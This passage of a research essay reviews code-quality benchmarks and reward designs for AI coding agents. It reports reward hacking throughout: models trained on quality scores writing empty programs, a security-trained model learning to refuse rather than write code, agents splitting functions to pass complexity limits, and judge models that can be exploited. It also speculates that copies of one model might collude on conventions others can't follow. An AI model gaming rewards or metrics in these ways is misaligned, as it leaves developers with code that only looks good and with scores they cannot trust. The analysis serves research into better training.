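The agents wrote much cleaner code from the first checkpoint, but in most cases it then deteriorated about as fast as before. Only GPT 5.4 with the list of habits produced code that was cleaner at the end of a problem than at the start. Asking for a plan also reduced erosion and verbosity, though by less, and it lowered the share of fully correct checkpoints for all three models. The two prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by about 12% on average.

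These results support METR's expectation that better prompts would fix some quality problems, but they show the limits of prompting. An agent can follow an instruction to write concise functions and still put each new feature in whichever function is nearest. A patch written under such a prompt may look much better to a maintainer even though later changes to the same program are still harder than they need to be.

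### Whether newer models write better code

Code quality did not improve steadily over the about fifteen months of model releases in METR's study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches did not work. The acceptance rate hardly changed with Claude Opus 4, although many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5, released between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

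On average, maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean that the gap was widening, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence, and it is compatible with a growing, stable or shrinking gap.

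SlopCodeBench includes several later models. The two families with the most releases moved in different directions:

| Model | Checkpoints passing tests of explicitly specified behaviour | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
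| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Both families got better at writing code that works, but only OpenAI's models also wrote markedly less eroded and less repetitive code. Erosion and repetition rose slightly for Claude Opus. The rises may be noise, since scores varied widely between checkpoints, but there is no sign of improvement. More capable models evidently don't automatically write cleaner code. The comparison doesn't show what OpenAI did differently, and each model ran in its own developer's coding tool, which may explain part of the difference.

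For newer models, the main evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and set out what they would require before merging a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some requirements are blockers, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of requirements it meets, including non-blocking ones such as readability.

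The grader uses ordinary tests to check behaviour and other programs to check that the patch changes only the files it needed to. It also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have detected the problem. A language model judges qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written criteria. Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and checks that the grader doesn't reject a valid but unusual one.

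One task shows the kind of fault this can catch. It asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that sends every warning to standard error, a program's usual channel for error messages. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines directly to standard error. The output is what the task requested. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file and the rest will still go to standard error. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. Another maintainer might have merged it with a comment, so the number of patches counted as unusable depends on many such choices.

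Scores have risen quickly. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark. The two versions are not strictly comparable. For instance, version 1.1 gives zero to any attempt that consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. That rule can't explain the rise, because it could only have lowered the later score.

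Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) set a higher standard than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the added requirements concern thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in neighbouring code that the request did not mention.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
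| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |

Models that scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 are up to 28 points apart on version 2.0. The two leaders lost about 10 points each, while Kimi K3 lost more than 26. Some models that seemed nearly as good as the leaders on smaller tasks were apparently much less able to meet maintainers' requirements on larger ones.

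The 45.5% score is an average of the patches' scores, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. If an agent attempts a task five times, and two attempts score zero for missing a blocker while the others score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its average is 0.48 although 60% of its patches cleared every blocker. The scores also don't measure the gap that METR measured, because a patch that doesn't work and a patch that works but breaks a design rule both get zero. A higher score may therefore come from better code, from code that works more often, or from both. To separate these causes, Cognition would have to report how many of the patches that passed the behavioural tests failed on something else.

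Outsiders can't easily check the grading because Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI lists the results for version 1.1, but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard. The rise from 34.3% to 54.6% is good evidence that newer models more often produce patches that meet maintainers' written requirements. It is still uncertain whether a larger share of their test-passing patches is usable. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat METR's blinded review with models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

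## Adding code-quality scores to the test reward

The easiest way to train for code quality is to score the quality of each attempt and add that score to the test reward. The scorer can be a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it and reports defects or complexity) or a judge model that reads the code. The result depends mostly on what the score measures and on whether code that fails its tests still gets credit for quality.

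### Cyclomatic complexity

The best-known number that a static analyser computes is cyclomatic complexity, the count of independent paths that SlopCodeBench's erosion measure builds on. To calculate it for a function, draw every step of the function as a point, including a single exit, and every possible move between steps as an arrow. With E arrows and N points, the complexity is E − N + 2. For an ordinary function, this equals the number of decisions plus one, where each `if` and each loop is a decision. (Many tools also count each `and` or `or`.)

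Here is a function that checks a new username:

```python
def check_name(name, taken):
    if not name:
        return "empty"
    for character in name:
        if character not in ALLOWED:
            return "bad character"
    if name in taken:
        return "taken"
    return "ok"
```

The code has three `if`s and one loop, so its cyclomatic complexity is 4 + 1 = 5. Its control-flow graph has 12 edges and 9 nodes, which gives the same answer (12 − 9 + 2 = 5).

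The number ignores much of what makes code readable. Renaming `taken` to `q7` leaves it at 5. Moving the loop into a helper function, `has_bad_character`, lowers it, because the main function then has a complexity of 4 and the helper 3. But the two add up to 7, and a reader has to look in two places. Whether the split is an improvement depends on whether the helper makes sense on its own, which the number doesn't measure.

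### When an empty program earns half the reward

Suppose a developer gives tests and quality equal weight:

reward = 0.5 × pass + 0.5 × quality,

where pass is 1 or 0 and quality runs from 0 to 1. An empty function has no defects for the analyser to report, so its quality is 1 and it earns 0.5. On a hard task, an honest attempt might have a 10% chance of passing and a quality of 0.6. Its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so training favours the empty function. With these weights, an honest attempt of quality q does better than an empty one only if its chance of passing is above 1 − q, which is 40% in this example.

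The usual repair is a gate, which counts quality only if the tests pass:

reward = pass × (0.5 + 0.5 × quality).

The empty function now earns 0 and the honest attempt expects 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

In real training runs, models have learned to earn quality rewards without writing working code. In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model rewarded only for quality learned to write empty programs and bare comments. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write secure code with an all-or-nothing reward from a security analyser, and the model learned that a reply containing no code always counts as secure. They then gave the full reward of 1 only to secure code and 0.8 to a refusal without code, since the model should refuse some malicious requests.

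Under that rule, if the model's code is secure less than 80% of the time on some kind of task, refusing earns more reward on average than trying. Liu and colleagues also trained on ordinary programming problems with tests and on harmless security questions where refusing earned no reward, which discourages refusing.

A gate also has to check something that trivial code can't satisfy. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward from Pylint, a widely used Python analyser, that applies only if the program parses, or has valid syntax, but a one-line program that does nothing also parses. Sijwali and Saha's *SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds a security score to a functional reward that gives partial credit to programs that parse, run and print something. Its small evaluation produced no security findings, so it can't show whether the security score helped.

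Gating has its own cost, which the earlier group of eight programs can illustrate. Two of the four clean programs passed and three of the four tangled ones did. Suppose the analyser gives each clean program 0.9 and each tangled one 0.5. Under GRPO, the advantages add up as follows:

| Reward | Four clean programs | Four tangled programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | −1.03 | +1.03 |
| Tests, plus quality if they pass | −0.43 | +0.43 |
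| Tests plus quality, without a gate | +0.63 | −0.63 |

The gated reward more than halves the incentive to write tangled code, but only the ungated reward reverses it, partly because clean programs that don't work lose less reward.

A gate is most useful on tasks that the model already solves, because the gated reward still distinguishes clean programs from tangled ones when all eight programs pass. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If four passing programs score 0.81 for quality and four score 0.80, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 0.9 and 0.5. On easy tasks, trivial differences in an analyser's scores can therefore affect training as strongly as important ones.

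### REAL: training against a type checker and a security detector

Yao and colleagues call their method REAL. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using PPO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't rely on group averages. The reward is

α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed,

where quality is 1 if the detector finds no defects and 0 otherwise. The paper's overview describes a plain average of the two parts, which corresponds to α = 0.5. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

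For maintainability, they trained on 2,038 algorithm problems and tested on 519. The detector was MyPy, a tool that checks whether a Python program uses data types consistently. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on the test problems.

| Method | Passes all tests | No defects found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Prompt asking for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
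| Training on examples of maintainable code | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reward for tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward for quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Reward for both (REAL) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding the quality score did not reduce the number of tests this model passed, even though the reward had no gate. The threshold of 1 − q may explain this. The errors MyPy reports are fairly easy to fix, so a program that really attempts the task can score close to 1 for quality. At an average quality score of 0.92, it needs to pass only about 8% of its tests to get a higher reward than an empty program.

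When the smallest model was rewarded only for quality, 99.8% of its programs had no defects, but the share that passed the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%, as expected if many of them were trivial. The largest model lost almost no ability under the same reward, probably because it could add type annotations to the programs it would have written anyway. When rewarded for both quality and passing the tests, the smallest model passed the tests on 30.6% of problems.

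The security experiments give the clearest evidence that a test reward can damage a quality it doesn't measure. In one set of tasks, SafeSQL, the model writes programs that look things up in a database. If a program pastes the user's input straight into the database command, an attacker can type in commands of their own, which is called SQL injection. The detector traces the input through the program to check whether it reaches the database without protection. Before training, 88.2% of the largest model's programs were free of this defect. After training on tests alone, only 5.9% were, although more programs passed the tests. With REAL, all the programs for the 85 test tasks were free of the defect, and 85.9% also passed the tests.

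On a broader set of security tasks, SecCodePLT+, the share of the largest model's programs that both worked and had no defects rose from 11.0% to 61.6%. Training on either part of the reward alone reached just 28.7%. The smallest model did better when it learned from examples of secure code (45.7%) than with REAL's reinforcement learning (39.6%).

Yao and colleagues also replaced the detector with tests written to expose security problems. The largest model then scored 31.7% on SecCodePLT+, about half of REAL's result. But this comparison is biased towards REAL, because the detector that supplied its reward also graded the results.

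The same problem affects the maintainability results, and MyPy covers only a small part of what makes code maintainable. In one of the paper's examples, a function converts temperatures but declares the temperature to be text. MyPy reports that the function doesn't declare its return type and that it does arithmetic on text. Fixing these errors would help the next programmer who works on the code. But a 300-line function full of one-letter names would get a full score as long as its types were consistent. The detector was the only measure of the code's quality, and no one tried to change the code. The rise from 15.8% to 92.3% therefore shows that the model learned to write code that passes MyPy, which may or may not have made the code easier to extend.

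### A broader score and a check by people

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a score that covers much more. Their library combines existing analysers with checks of their own. Among other things, it looks for high cyclomatic complexity, unused code, missing documentation, poor names, security weaknesses, slow loops and careless handling of errors. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to W, then

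quality = 1 / (1 + W).

A program with no findings scores 1, one low-severity finding (weight 1) lowers the score to 0.5, and one critical finding lowers it to 0.09. The formula doesn't adjust for length, so a longer program with the same rate of findings scores lower.

The total reward is a weighted sum of correct formatting (0.2), the share of tests passed (0.3) and quality (0.5), and no part is conditional on another. Robeyns and Aitchison found standard benchmark problems too simple to reveal many quality faults, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 200 Python problems, each with flawed starting code to improve. They trained three small models with this reward and compared them with versions trained without the quality part.

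| Model | Quality, without → with quality reward | Share of tests passed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

OLMo's share of tests passed fell by almost nine points, although the paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness. With the weights used, that 0.088 drop lowered the reward by about 0.026, while a 0.073 gain in quality raised it by about 0.037. After training, OLMo's tests and quality together contributed an average of 0.497 to the reward, slightly less than the 0.5 that an empty program with no findings would have received. The drop may be partly noise, since the study used few problems, but a developer who used these weights on harder tasks could expect similar losses in correctness.

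To see whether the models had only learned to raise their analyser scores, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of Qwen's solutions, one from each version of the model, without saying which was which. The evaluators preferred the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is better evidence than another analyser score, and REAL has no equivalent. But the evaluators only clicked on the snippet they thought was better quality and, like the raters behind a preference score, didn't have to work with the code afterwards. Nobody ran this check for Llama or for OLMo, the model that lost correctness.

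The paper's examples are mixed. In one, the quality-trained model removed an unused import, declared its types and replaced a clumsy loop with a single line. In another, its program computed a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the input and never used it. A third program imported Python's mathematics library without using it, a fault that the unused-code check should catch.

### Judge models and rubrics

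A judge model can assess things an analyser misses, such as whether a name is misleading or whether a design fits the rest of the project. Developers can give it a rubric (a written list of criteria) or train a reward model specifically on judgments of code.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) is the most thorough attempt at such a reward model. The researchers collected more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight programming languages, with one program in each pair better on one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability. Many pairs come from GitHub. If a programmer changed a single file to make it more readable, the version after the change counts as the better one. Paul and colleagues then trained models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the Bradley–Terry method, adding an instruction specifying which criterion to apply.

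On readability and maintainability, the largest model picked the better program in 87.6% of the test pairs, compared with 75.5% for the best existing reward model in the comparison. Learning to judge correctness doesn't seem to be enough for judging readability. An 8-billion-parameter version trained only on correctness pairs got 62.3% on readability, while the version trained on all five criteria got 86.1%.

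The 87.6% combines results from two sources of test pairs, and the model did much better on one than the other. Most pairs came from GitHub changes that Paul and colleagues had gathered in the same way as the training data, but from other projects and later dates. The model was right on 90.2% of these. The other 128 pairs came from an older benchmark, NoFunEval, in which a static analyser had confirmed that the change fixed a maintainability problem. The model was right on 59.4% of those. With so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 68%, so the model may be barely better than chance on maintainability fixes of this kind. It may have learned more about what programmers' tidying-up usually looks like than about what makes code maintainable.

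Paul and colleagues also tested the reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks known to fool judges. The largest model did best, choosing the correct program 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the language. But using it as a reward in training would strongly reward a coding model for finding the tricks that fool it in the remaining fifth of cases. No one knows how serious this problem would be, because Paul and colleagues used their reward models only to choose between or rank existing programs and never trained a coding model with them.

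Others have used rubrics in training, but not to reward readable or maintainable code. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge chose between possible next steps while a coding agent was repairing software. Its four equally weighted criteria covered how the agent worked: whether it followed a sensible sequence of steps, gathered useful information, planned with what it had learned and avoided careless mistakes. Huang and colleagues kept an attempt only if its final patch passed the tests, then trained the agent on 500 of these attempts. This raised its success on SWE-bench Verified more than training on attempts selected by tests alone. Working this way may well lead to tidier code, but the main measure was again whether the tests passed.

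In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes judges that scored web pages on function, visual quality, layout and ease of use. The team considers such judges close to what users want and says they take few resources to run, but that a stronger model can easily exploit them. According to the self-reported account in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge model reads every submission that passes the tests and cuts the reward to zero for cheating, but does not score quality.

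None of these projects trained a model on a judge's score for readability or maintainability and then checked the code with anything but that judge. Such gaps are common. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies on improving the quality of model-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. It also found that optimising a single automated score encourages gaming, and its comparison of 66 techniques with best-of-n sampling gives little reason to trust gains measured by a method's own score.

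### Feedback while the agent works

A developer can also show an agent quality measurements of its code as it works, without retraining it. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) did this with four recent models in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. Each time the agent changed a file, a tool measured the edited functions and sent the agent a list of those with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, starting with the most complex, and a request to bring them under the limit. The `check_name` function above has a complexity of 5, so it would not have been on the list.

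Regular messages might improve an agent's code even without measurements, so a control group received the same instructions at the same times without the list. Other groups received a report of the changed lines that the agent's own tests didn't run, either alone or with the list.

The table shows erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions with a complexity above 10. The agents either extended their own programs in SlopCodeBench or rebuilt 25 Python libraries from their specifications in the Commit0 benchmark.

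| Model | SlopCodeBench: reminder only | Change with complexity list | Commit0: reminder only | Change with complexity list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | 0.251 | −0.123 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | 0.231 | −0.120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | 0.122 | −0.070 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.311 | −0.266 |

On SlopCodeBench, the list removed nearly all the erosion, keeping it at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues' prompts had rarely slowed the deterioration, so repeating a specific measurement apparently works better than giving general advice once. Claude Haiku 5.5 is an exception, since the reminder alone lowered its erosion by 0.383. On a third benchmark, where agents updated large existing projects, the effect was much smaller and was clear for only two of the four models.

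A lower score did not always mean simpler code, because an agent can get a function under the limit by splitting it up, as with `has_bad_character`. To measure this effect, Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that were used only once back into the functions that called them, in both the feedback and the control groups. After the merge, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion between the groups remained on SlopCodeBench, and 3% to 46% on Commit0, for the three models other than Haiku. Some of the simplification was real, because total branching on SlopCodeBench fell by 14% to 21% for these models, and their code also became less verbose. On Commit0, though, total branching hardly changed for DeepSeek and GLM.

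On SlopCodeBench, agents that received only the report on untested lines wrote more eroded code than the control group, with an average rise in erosion of 0.057. Improving one quality can worsen another that nobody is monitoring, whether agents receive the measurement as a message or as a reward.

The feedback had no clear effect on whether the programs worked, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest loss. With both reports, the data were compatible with a loss of six percentage points or more for at least one model on each benchmark. One analysis of SlopCodeBench did find a small loss, with the odds of passing a test about 18% lower.

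For a developer who mainly wants lower complexity, feedback is the easier method to try first. It needs no training run, it works on models whose weights the developer can't change, and the metric is easy to replace if agents start gaming it. But it has to run every time the agent works, whereas a trained model should keep writing simpler code without it. The evidence for training comes from older models with at most 7 billion parameters, and none of these studies compared the two methods on the same model.

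Training agents for thousands of steps with low complexity as a reward would probably make the function-splitting worse. These agents had only been asked to stay under a limit, and much of their improvement still came from moving code into new functions. A test gate wouldn't prevent this, because the split programs still work. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to stay correct for longer as agents keep extending it, but they haven't tested this, and static metrics have so far been poor predictors of later failures.

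## Rewarding code that the next author can build on

Complexity scores and judges' ratings only predict how easy code will be to change. A developer can test this by giving the finished code and a new task to another author and scoring whether that author succeeds. For the Django username repair, the new task might be to permit apostrophes. The reward would then favour a solution that keeps the username pattern in one place, without anyone having to define good structure.

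The best template for such a reward is CodeThread, a framework that Patel, Hou and colleagues presented in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026). They built it to compare agents' code with people's, but it has most of the parts a training environment would need.

### How CodeThread turns one task into two

CodeThread takes a task in the SWE-bench format and first has an agent rewrite the human code that the issue concerns:

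1. It deletes the bodies of the relevant functions and leaves their names and inputs in place.
2. A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent fills it in.
3. CodeThread keeps the agent's version only if it passes every test of existing behaviour and still fails every test for the original issue. The second condition removes cases in which the agent has already resolved the issue by accident.
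4. An agent then tries to resolve the original issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's code. The benchmark's own tests decide whether it succeeds.

Patel and colleagues call the two conditions human-then-agent and agent-then-agent. The same model does the follow-on task in both, so the only planned difference is who wrote the code it inherits.

The study drew 1,377 suitable tasks from four benchmarks and tested four models, with one attempt per task and condition. The models passed the filter on different tasks, so the main comparison covers only the 406 tasks on which all four passed. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when agents built on agent code instead of human code.

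| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The largest drop, 13.1 points, is one of the more reliable figures because it represents 34 of 259 tasks. The FeatBench results are much weaker evidence, since Claude gained only one task there and GPT-5 lost only two. Over all four benchmarks, GPT-5 solved 187 of the 406 tasks whichever code it started from, so building on agent code does not hurt every model's results. Averaged over the models, the drop was 8.2 points for refactoring tasks, which reorganise existing code, and 4.1 points for bug fixes.

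Patel and colleagues also looked at every task each model had attempted, including those outside the shared set. In 454 cases, a model succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. In 292 of these (64.3%), the model succeeded when it started from the human code. Many of the 454 probably reflect luck, since an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, but luck alone should divide them about evenly between the two starting points.

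The design may favour human code in two ways. The projects' developers wrote the follow-on tests for the human version, and some tests may depend on details that the description in step 2 left out. The models may also have seen the published fixes during training, and a remembered fix would fit the human version better.

### What went wrong in the agents' code

To find out why attempts on human code succeeded more often, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 differing cases with complete data. The regression estimates how each factor changes the odds that the attempt on human code was the one that succeeded.

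Four static measures of the inherited code had almost no predictive value: cyclomatic complexity, a variant that gives extra weight to nested branches, the number of statements, and a measure based on counts of operators and operands. Their margins of error are wide enough to allow for a moderate effect. A better predictor was whether the agent's version checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the human version. When it did, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model labelled these differences, and a person agreed with this classification in 48 of the 50 labels they reviewed.

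In one case, the human code stored the time of a component's latest heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running. The agent's version returned without storing it, and no existing test caught the omission. The agent doing the follow-on task did not fix it, so the program returned an empty date and failed the new test.

That is an ordinary bug, and the code around it may have been easy to extend. A next-author reward would therefore partly test whether the original code was correct. This is useful, but if most of the benefit came from catching bugs, better tests on the first task would achieve it with less effort.

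The regression leaves most of the gap unexplained, since all its factors together accounted for only a small part of the variation. Patel and colleagues also used a language model to examine 262 cases in which only the attempt on human code succeeded and the agent's version differed in more than style. The model attributed the failure to that difference in 20.6% of them and classified it as unrelated in 74.4%.

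### A worked example of the reward

The following reward is an illustration, not a method that anyone has tested. Suppose two solutions to the same task pass all their tests. A test reward gives both of them 1. The developer now gives each solution to an agent with a follow-on task and repeats the follow-on eight times. Agents succeed six times with solution A and three times with solution B. With the same kind of gate as in the quality rewards,

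reward = pass × (0.5 + 0.5 × follow-on success rate),

- solution A gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 6/8 = 0.875
- solution B gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/8 = 0.6875

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The difference between the rewards is 0.1875, with a standard error of about 0.115. The approximate 95% interval, −0.04 to 0.41, includes zero, so the two solutions could be equally easy to extend. If the true success rates were 75% and 37.5%, eight attempts each would put the solutions in the right order about 91% of the time. But the average gap in CodeThread was about five points, from 51% to 46%. With true rates that close, eight attempts each would give the right order just under half the time, a tie about a fifth of the time and the wrong order about a third. Separating rates of 55% and 45% by two standard errors takes about 200 attempts per solution.

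GRPO magnifies small differences within a group, so it can turn this noise into large advantages even when eight passing solutions are equally easy to extend. The errors should largely cancel out over many tasks, but until then they slow learning.

The follow-on attempts are also expensive. If five of eight solutions pass and each gets eight follow-on attempts, the total rises from eight runs to 48, or six times as many. If all eight pass, the total is 72, or nine times as many. Each follow-on is a full coding task. Patel and colleagues allowed up to 250 steps and $3 per run, and at that limit the 64 follow-on runs for one group would cost $192.

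A developer could instead run one follow-on attempt per solution and train on more tasks. Solution A would then get 1 about three quarters of the time and 0.5 otherwise, which still averages 0.875. Each reward would be noisier, but the same budget would cover a wider range of code and changes.

The choice of next author matters as much as the number of attempts. A very capable agent may succeed with any code, and a very weak one may always fail, so either could give every solution the same reward. The next author may also fail because of its own mistakes. Giving every solution in a group the same follow-on task and next author makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether the original author or the next one caused a particular failure. *The Verification Horizon* lists this problem of dividing credit for an outcome among several agents or many steps as unsolved.

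Nobody knows how a model would game this reward, but some strategies seem likely. If follow-on tasks were predictable, the model could build the next feature in advance or add settings for every change it expected, which would clutter the code for everyone else. It could fill the code with comments addressed to the next agent. And if copies of one model played both roles, they might settle on conventions that other agents and people find hard to follow. Hiding the follow-on tasks, varying them and using several different models as next authors should reduce the reward these strategies earn.

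A short search found no published training run that rewarded code for being easy for the next author to build on. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a run that recent training more closely resembles. It trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of target checks that the model's work passed, or zero if it broke any test of existing behaviour. The model improved on several benchmarks, and its typical attempts on two of them became 24% to 35% shorter. This reward discourages the model from breaking existing code, but it does not depend on whether anyone can extend what the model writes.

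### Measuring the cost of later changes

The closest published formula to a next-author reward comes from Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*. They define a program's maintainability by the total cost of all the changes it will need, with later changes counting for less. Nobody can simulate every future change, so they estimate the cost from a sample of first changes:

estimated cost ≈ (1/N) × the sum of the costs of N different changes to the original program.

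Wang, Ling and colleagues did not train anything, but using the negative of this measure as a reward would be a small step. MaintainCoder is a chain of prompted agents that analyse the requirements, choose a design, criticise it, write the code and debug it. To test the finished programs, the researchers had one fixed model, GPT-4o-mini, modify them. Each change added a feature, altered the inputs or outputs, stored the data differently, or added error handling.

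On one set of problems, GPT-4o-mini produced a correct modified program within five attempts 35.5% of the time when it started from its own ordinary code, and 50.5% of the time when it started from code written with MaintainCoder. On two harder sets, the figure rose from 24.2% to 32.6% and from 23.4% to 27.3%. Some of these gains may come from more reliable starting programs, since on the last set MaintainCoder also raised the share of original problems solved from 46% to 57%. A gated reward would better separate reliability from ease of modification, because it would compare only programs that had passed their original tests.

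The experiment also shows that measuring the next author's effort relative to program length can be misleading. On the first set of problems, the lines that the next author had to change fell from 140% of the original program's length to 29.4%, even though their number rose slightly, from 17 to 19. The percentage fell because the original programs had become much longer, so a reward based on it would encourage a model to pad its code.

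*MaintainCoder* looks only one change ahead, while *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows a codebase through up to 20 rounds of changes. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real project and works towards a version that came, on average, 233 days and 71 recorded changes later. In each round, one agent looks at the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements in plain language. A second agent implements them in the code left by the previous round.

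Progress after each round is how far the agents have closed the gap in passing tests between the starting code and the target version. If the starting code passes 80 tests and the target version passes 100, a codebase that passes 90 scores 0.5. If it passes only 70, the loss of 10 is divided by the original 80, for a score of −0.125. The overall result, EvoScore, is an average over the rounds that weights round i by γ^i, so a γ above 1 makes later rounds count more.

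Suppose one set of agents scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 over three rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With γ = 1, both average 0.5. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the first set averages 0.43 and the second 0.63. This weighting is meant to favour agents that start slowly but leave code that can be extended in later rounds.

EvoScore can't show whether the code itself was the reason for success. The same model writes the code and extends it, as in SlopCodeBench, so a strong programmer can do well despite a poor design. CodeThread gives a cleaner measure of how easy code is to extend because it changes the inherited code while keeping the next author the same. SWE-CI is more useful for showing how often long sequences of changes go wrong. Most of the 20 models it tested got through fewer than 25% of tasks without breaking a previously passing test, and only two, both Claude Opus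 models, did so in more than half.

Chen and colleagues give another reason to prefer follow-on tasks to static scores. On the tasks that models solved, code from 15 of the 20 models usually scored better than the human code on Pylint's style checks, but code from all 20 usually scored worse on the maintainability index, a combined score that includes cyclomatic complexity. Rewarding one score would therefore train models towards a different idea of good code than rewarding the other, and neither score measures whether the next change will succeed.

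### When two authors work at the same time

In many projects, two people change the same code at once and then have to combine their work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether coding agents can do this, using 652 tasks. Two agents start from identical copies of a codebase, and each gets a different feature to build. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. The agents work on separate machines and can message each other. When they finish, the grader merges their patches and runs the tests for both features on the result. A small model resolves trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that these don't count as failures.

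As a comparison, a single agent built both features. GPT-5 succeeded 48% of the time alone and 28% in a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 26%, and MiniMax-M2 from 36% to 14%. Messages between paired agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise success, because patches can merge cleanly and still rest on incompatible assumptions.

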